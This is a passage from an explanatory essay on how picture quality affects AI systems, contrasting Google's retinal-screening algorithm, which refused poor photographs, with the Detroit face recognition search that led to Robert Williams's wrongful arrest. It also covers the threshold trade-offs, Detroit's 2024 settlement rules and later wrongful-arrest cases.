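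### Who was right about the refused pictures

*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) gives some reason to doubt that the system was too strict, despite the nurses' complaints. This earlier study tested Google's algorithm on stored photographs from Thailand and compared it with the regional graders who read such photographs for the screening programme.

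| | Algorithm accepted | Algorithm refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepted | 25,348 | 1,765 |
| Grader refused | 1,239 | 1,591 |

The algorithm refused 11% of the photographs and the graders refused 9%, but the graders had accepted more than half of the photographs that the algorithm refused.

Expert adjudicators then reviewed 982 of the disagreements. In 603 of these, the algorithm had refused a photograph that the grader accepted, and the adjudicators agreed with the algorithm 91% of the time. In the other 379, the grader had refused a photograph that the algorithm accepted, and the adjudicators agreed with the grader 59% of the time. Most of the disputed refusals therefore seem to have been justified, at least by the adjudicators' standards. The algorithm was wrong more often when it accepted a disputed photograph than when it refused one.

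This doesn't prove that the clinic nurses were wrong. They were different people working with different photographs, and the adjudicators reviewed only about a third of the disagreements. The nurses may also have been answering a different question. A nurse who sees a healthy-looking retina with one dark corner may reasonably think the patient is probably fine, while the quality check is meant to assess whether that corner could be hiding something.

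Whether a picture is good enough also depends on the diagnosis. When the algorithm checked the same photographs for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, it rejected 15% of them, compared with 11% for retinopathy. A user who sees only "poor quality" can't tell whether the picture is still good enough for one of the two diagnoses.

### Where to set the threshold

Refusing poor pictures prevents errors but also discards correct answers, as in the example with 200 photographs. With a quality score, the designer can choose how many pictures to refuse. Suppose a system scores the quality of 1,000 eye photographs from 0 to 100. It would make 12 errors on the 600 photographs that score 75 or more, 15 on the 250 that score from 50 to 74, 15 on the 100 that score from 25 to 49, and 18 on the 50 that score below 25.

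| Refuse scores below | Photographs refused | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers given | Error rate of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 0 | 60 | 6.0% |
| 25 | 50 | 32 | 42 | 4.4% |
| 50 | 150 | 117 | 27 | 3.2% |
| 75 | 400 | 352 | 12 | 2.0% |

Refusing the worst photographs prevents the most errors per refusal. Refusing the 50 lowest-scoring photographs prevents 18 errors, or about one for every three refusals. Raising the threshold from 50 to 75 requires another 250 refusals but prevents only 15 more errors, or about one for every 17 refusals.

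The best threshold depends on how much harm an error does compared with a refusal. Let *L* be the cost of an error, *R* the cost of a refusal, and *e* the error rate for photographs of a given quality. If a refused patient eventually gets the right diagnosis by another route, the system should refuse those photographs when

$$e > \frac{R}{L}.$$

If an error is ten times as bad as a refusal, the system should refuse groups of photographs with an error rate above 10%. In the example, that means a threshold of 50. If the clinic then finds a way to make a refusal half as bad, the limit falls to 5%, and the system should also refuse the photographs that score from 50 to 74, since their error rate is 6%.

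In the Thai project, specialists reviewed refused pictures before referring anyone, which made a refusal less of a burden on patients. This can justify a stricter threshold if specialists have the time. But in the example, the stricter threshold would give them 400 photographs to review instead of 150, and Thailand introduced the system because it had too few specialists.

The threshold also affects how accurate a system appears to be. With the same classifier, the system in the example is 94% accurate if it must classify every photograph and 98% accurate if it can refuse the worst 400. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024) compared two real eye-screening systems, IDx-DR and RetCAD, using only patients whose pictures had passed both systems' quality checks. IDx-DR had already accepted all 779 available patients, and RetCAD's check excluded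 another 21. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore couldn't fairly compare how the two systems handle poor pictures. A buyer needs to know the share of patients refused as well as the accuracy for the rest.

### Taking the picture again

A poor photograph is easiest to replace while the patient is still at the camera. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* (2021) tested DeepDR, a system that checked each photograph as soon as it was taken. It flagged 1,487 of 5,176 photographs (28.7%) of people over 65. The operators retook each flagged photograph only once, because the camera's flash makes the pupil shrink.

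Of the new photographs, 71.6% were good enough, which cut the share of inadequate ones from 28.7% to about 8%. Replacing the flagged photographs also raised the share of mild cases that DeepDR detected (its sensitivity) from 78.5% to 87.6%. DeepDR detected most of the mild cases even with the poor photographs, so if a retake isn't possible, a doctor may still want to see its answer, with a clear warning that it could have missed something.

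A retake is less likely to help if the conditions that spoiled the first picture haven't changed. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a study in which American primary care clinics struggled to take usable retinal photographs, partly because camera operators made mistakes. Robotic cameras might prevent some of them.

Sometimes the patient's eye makes it hard to take a usable picture. In a study summarised by the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023), 45% of 1,052 patients needed drops to widen their pupils before a camera could take one. Even with drops, 87 patients (about 8%) had no usable picture, so the system could not give them a result. It detected every case of disease among the rest. Older patients were more likely to need drops, and more likely to get no result even after having them. Differences in retinal pigmentation between ethnic groups may also affect picture quality.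 A clinic that monitors only the accuracy of the system's answers could therefore miss that some groups of patients get no result more often than others.

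## Police searches with poor photographs

Google's eye-screening system rejected many poor pictures, but the face recognition system that led Detroit police to Robert Williams accepted one that its operator rated "poor" and returned 486 possible matches. In January 2020, police arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters for stealing watches that another man had taken. This was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face recognition match, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams.

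The lawsuit that followed produced an unusually full record of one search. Some of it comes from Williams's side, including the complaint and a report by Michael King, a computer scientist his lawyers paid as an expert. But the state police employees who ran the search also testified, and they agree with King on the main facts.

### The picture of the shoplifter

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), he was in the shop for two minutes, mostly with his back to the cameras, which filmed him from above and from a distance. Five months later, Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police. An examiner there, Jennifer Coulson, chose one and cropped out the other people.

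In *Expert Witness Report*, King (2023) estimated that the man's face measured 43 × 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. It was in shadow, turned away from the camera and partly under the cap. Mugshots in a NIST test averaged 113 pixels between the eyes, and even webcam pictures averaged 38. King knew of no large test on faces as small as this one.

Many open-source face recognition networks use input images of 112 × 112 pixels. Enlarging this face to that size would give it more than six times as many pixels, but software can only estimate the new pixels from neighbouring ones. The commercial algorithms in this search may have used a smaller size, but King thinks they too would have had to enlarge the face.

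Coulson's form listed 13 facial features. She recorded that the cap, hair or camera angle at least partly hid eight of them, and that the other five (eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair) appeared consistent with a photograph of Williams. Almost four years later, in *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), she gave a longer list of similarities that included the position of the tips of the ears, which she had described on the form as not fully visible.

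King argues that a picture with so few pixels can show skin tone, sex and general appearance, but not features that would single out one person. The low-resolution experiment by Merino and colleagues, which King helped write up, supports this, although its participants, unlike Coulson, had no training in comparing faces.

### A list that is always full

The state police system compared the picture with about 49 million photographs, including driver's licences and mugshots, using algorithms from two companies, Rank One and NEC. Krystal Howard, who managed the unit, said in *Videotaped deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023) that each algorithm returned either 243 photographs or none, with a similarity score out of 1,000 under each one. The state police had set no minimum score.

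Howard thought that an algorithm returned nothing when it couldn't find a face or the facial points it needed. Otherwise, it ranked the database by similarity and returned the top 243, however weak the resemblance. All 243 were wrong if the thief wasn't in the database, and at least 242 were wrong if he was in it once.

A minimum score would allow the system to answer "nobody", but it wouldn't remove every look-alike. If a database holds *N* photographs of other people, and each has a probability *f* of passing the threshold, then

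$$\text{expected false matches} = N \times f.$$

| False match rate | 10,000 photographs | 1 million photographs | 49 million photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 490 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 | 49 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.9 |

At a false match rate of one in 10,000, which NIST uses in its phone example, a search of 49 million photographs would produce about 4,900 false matches. The real number depends on the picture, the threshold, who is in the database and the demographic group. NIST has found that false match rates often differ between groups by a factor of 10 or more, which is at least the difference between one row of the table and the next.

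Williams was ninth on Rank One's list, so his photograph had outscored all but eight of about 49 million. Even the last photograph on the list had outscored 99.9995% of the database. An examiner who opens such a list will find striking resemblances, because the software has selected for them. A search of millions of faces should turn up several people who look this much like the thief even if the thief isn't among them, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it might be if a detective had met such a person by chance.

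As in Michigan, police searches in New York could return long lists. An affidavit published by NACDL (2019), an association of American defence lawyers, describes lists of 200 or more candidates. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested systems in which both the list length and the minimum score are adjustable (NPL, 2025). Police who want leads have a reason to set the minimum low, since a poor picture can push the right person's score below it.

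### Warnings in the results

Coulson did take account of image quality. With a clear picture, she usually compared about the first 25 candidates, because the right person would normally be among them. With a poorer one, she compared up to about 150. Blur can lower the right person's rank, so a longer search makes sense if they are somewhere on the list. If they aren't, the 125 extra candidates give the examiner more chances to mistake a stranger for them. Like many people in the experiments with noisy images, Coulson used the software more when the picture was poor. The longer search probably made no difference to Williams, who was in the top 25 anyway.

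Other evidence against the match didn't depend on seeing the thief's face clearly. The photograph of Williams on the list came from an expired licence. His current licence photograph was also in the database, but neither algorithm returned it. King estimates that the two licences dated from about 2013 and 2017. If Williams had been the thief, the newer photograph should have been at least as likely to match a picture from 2018. Coulson testified that she hadn't checked whether the licence on the list was current.

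NEC's list didn't include Williams. This is weaker evidence, because Howard called the NEC algorithm "antiquated" and said that the state police hadn't paid for updates. The system also sent the picture to the FBI, whose software returned no candidates. King suspects that the picture was too poor, but Coulson didn't ask for the reason and nobody established it.

She also paid no attention to the similarity scores. At her deposition, she agreed when Detroit's lawyer asked whether two of the databases had found the picture "suitable enough to generate a gallery", meaning a list of candidates. But a full list shows only that the software detected a face it could process. Howard even saw it as an advantage that NEC's replacement returned lists more often. An algorithm that rejects fewer pictures also gives examiners fewer warnings about poor ones.

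### From a lead to an arrest

Coulson sent her lead report to a more senior manager, who approved it four minutes later. The manager didn't receive the other candidates or the form on which Coulson had rated the picture "poor" and listed the hidden features. Detroit police didn't receive that form either, although they already had the picture and could see how bad it was.

The lead report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest. The report also included an instruction for detectives to investigate further.

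Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case in May 2019, tried to show photographs to the shop's staff. According to the ACLU's complaint, Shinola didn't want to make its employees appear in court. Bussa then arranged a photographic line-up for a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video.

The contractor compared six photographs with a still from the video and picked Williams. The complaint alleges that another detective had told her about the face recognition match beforehand, and that Bussa stood nearby during the line-up. The line-up used Williams's current licence photograph, which neither algorithm had ranked among its top 243.

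Bussa wrote in the warrant request that facial recognition "came back with a hit". According to the complaint, he left out that the source picture was dark and blurred, that the match was to an expired licence, and that the contractor wasn't an eyewitness. A magistrate approved the warrant in August 2019. Police arrested Williams the following January and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks later.

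### How much the poor picture mattered

The poor picture made a wrong lead more likely. It gave the algorithms less information to separate the thief from people who resembled him, and it hid features that might have led Coulson to reject Williams. A sharp picture might have put the thief at the top of the list, but only if he was in the database, and nobody could be sure that he was.

The line-up made the lead look stronger without adding much evidence. Software had picked Williams out of millions of photographs because he resembled the man in the picture, and an examiner had agreed. Someone comparing six faces with the same footage would probably choose him whether or not he was the thief. In the terms used for quality cues, the likelihood ratio of the contractor's choice was close to 1. The examiner, the manager and the contractor all relied on the same camera, so their judgments were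 not independent.

According to the complaint, a shop assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds in good light. Her memory could have provided new information, though even an eyewitness can mistake a look-alike for the real person. Police could also have looked for evidence other than faces. The complaint states that Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft. It also states that police had a licence plate number from other thefts that Bussa thought the same man had committed, and that nothing connected the plate to Williams.

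The picture also seems to have been good enough to clear Williams. During questioning, he held it beside his face, and his complaint says the officers then realised he wasn't the man in it. If that is accurate, a careful comparison in person could have prevented his arrest.

The poor picture therefore helps explain why Williams became a candidate, but not why police arrested him. Metro Times reported that James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". According to the ACLU (2024), in Detroit's other known wrongful arrests from face recognition, police also searched with security footage or other low-quality images, then put the resulting suspect in a photo line-up.

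### Detroit's rules since 2024

Detroit settled the case in June 2024 and agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The city did not admit liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) includes the new police rules, which the court can enforce for four years.

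| Step | In Williams's case | Rule since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Shoplifting | Only serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion |
| Source picture | Rated "poor" but searched | Staff must reject a picture that is "unsuitable" |
| Review | One examiner and one manager | Two examiners and a supervisor |
| Candidate's other photographs | No check that the licence was current | Examiners must disclose their number and dates |
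| Line-up | A contractor who had seen only the video | Eyewitnesses only, after police find independent evidence |
| Warrant request | Described the lead as a "hit" | Must include the lead report and rest on independent evidence |

The limit on crimes would have prevented the search for Williams, and the line-up rule would have excluded the contractor. The rule on image quality might have changed nothing, because it gives no minimum resolution and doesn't define "unsuitable", and Coulson testified that she had considered this picture suitable.

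The requirement for independent evidence is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the picture. Police can no longer request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up. They need other evidence, such as DNA or phone records, and two senior officers must approve the request in writing.

Detectives must complete training before requesting a search. The training covers how lighting, head angle, obstructions and image quality affect accuracy, and why a lead isn't an identification. It also covers evidence that the technology is less accurate for people with darker skin.

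Judges should now learn more about the search, because every lead report must state that errors increase as image quality falls and that the result will always be wrong if the suspect isn't in the database. But this warning is the same for every picture, so it doesn't help a judge tell which leads deserve more doubt.

Examiners must also record the flaws of each picture, such as poor light or low resolution. They may do so in either the lead report or a separate vetting report, but only the lead report has to accompany the warrant request. The lead report form has space for the original picture and any enhancements, but no box for flaws. A judge could therefore see a poor picture without seeing the examiner's description of its flaws.

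The rule on other photographs has a similar gap. It would have revealed that Williams had a newer licence photograph, but it doesn't clearly require examiners to say whether the search had returned it. (The form asks for the number of images "produced in gallery", which may be meant for this.)

Rules on image quality also need to cover existing leads. According to the complaint, Detroit introduced quality checks in April 2019, a few weeks after the search for Williams, and by September it had banned searches for non-violent thefts. Neither change led anyone to reconsider the lead before his arrest the following January. The settlement required Detroit to audit arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed face recognition leads, and to apply the new rules to active investigations before making an arrest.

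### What counts as a usable picture

The Michigan State Police had no fixed standard for source pictures when Howard testified in 2023. Examiners asked themselves whether they could see the eyes, nose, mouth and ears, and whether they would be confident testifying about what they saw. They could reject a picture, but they did not have to reject one for falling below a measured level of quality.

Police could also alter a poor photograph. Howard's deposition describes copying the visible half of a face to replace a missing half, though nobody did this to the picture in Williams's case. This can make a picture easier for software to process, but it adds no information about the missing half. Detroit's new rules allow enhancements, but examiners must disclose them.

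In *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches*, King (2023) recommends automatic checks of resolution, brightness and contrast before a search, and asks for stronger safeguards of this kind, particularly for low-level crimes. Companies had told King that some of their systems worked reliably with 35 pixels between the eyes if everything else about the picture was nearly ideal. A 35-pixel minimum would have ruled out the Shinola picture, which had about half that.

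A single number would still be a crude test. In Merino and colleagues' experiment, ArcFace remained accurate down to 10 pixels on pictures that were small but otherwise good. A picture with 40 pixels between the eyes could be much less useful if a cap and shadow hid half the face. A police force would need to test its own system and examiners on pictures like the ones it receives.

### Other wrongful arrests

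Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019 on suspicion of snatching a phone. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, a detective had searched with a distorted still that didn't clearly show the culprit's face. Oliver spent more than two days in jail.

An old photograph in the database can also be a problem. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Biometric Update's *Black woman matched by facial recognition alleges police misconduct in lawsuit* reports that the search had matched her to an eight-year-old mugshot, although a recent licence photograph was available. According to the affidavit published by NACDL, many algorithms become less accurate when two photographs are six or more years apart. A detective who checked only the quality of the source picture would miss this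 age gap.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. We can't calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches police made and how many mistakes never became public.

In newer lawsuits, the main complaint is that police failed to check the match. US marshals arrested a Tennessee woman named Lipps in July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that police treated the match as probable cause without other evidence, McConvey reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

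In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a similar lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio to proceed. Police had arrested Osorio for cheque fraud, but he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The principle applies however good the picture is, and it should, because reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment missed false matches between clear, passport-style photographs.

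Some officers can now photograph someone with a phone and immediately compare the picture with a database (NPL, 2025). If the first picture is poor, the officer can often take a better one, which isn't possible with old security footage. But a large database will still contain look-alikes, and an officer in the street has less time to check a match. Detroit's rules ban mobile face recognition.

### The case for using it as a source of leads

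The Michigan State Police defend face recognition as a way to generate leads, which detectives must then investigate. The software can be useful for this even if most of the candidates it returns are wrong. No examiner could look through 49 million photographs, but software can reduce them to a few hundred within minutes. King criticises the search for Williams but calls face recognition a very powerful tool.

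The best evidence on the accuracy of face recognition searches comes from good photographs. King's 2023 talk cites NIST's finding that the most accurate algorithms, searching databases of 12 million people with good portraits, failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches for people who were in the database. That figure is little help in estimating how often a dark still from a shop camera produces a correct lead.

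Craig, the former police chief, estimated that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself. He seems to have been giving a rough impression, but if only 4 in 100 leads were right, police would investigate 24 innocent people for every culprit they found. This could be worthwhile in a murder case if they began with discreet checks, such as whether the person was at work that day, but starting with an arrest would be indefensible.

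A search with a poor picture can therefore still be worthwhile, but the picture's quality should affect what police do with the result. Detroit's rules don't require anyone to measure whether it does. The police department must report how many searches it runs, how many produce leads and how many cases the technology helps with, but it doesn't have to report how many pictures it rejects or how many leads turn out to be wrong.

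The department's examiners now describe the quality of every picture before they search with it, so a researcher could use its records to compare leads from good and poor pictures. The comparison could cover how often each kind of lead was correct, how often detectives dropped it, and how much other evidence they gathered before asking for a warrant. If detectives treated both kinds alike even though leads from poor pictures were wrong more often, the quality descriptions would not be changing their decisions.
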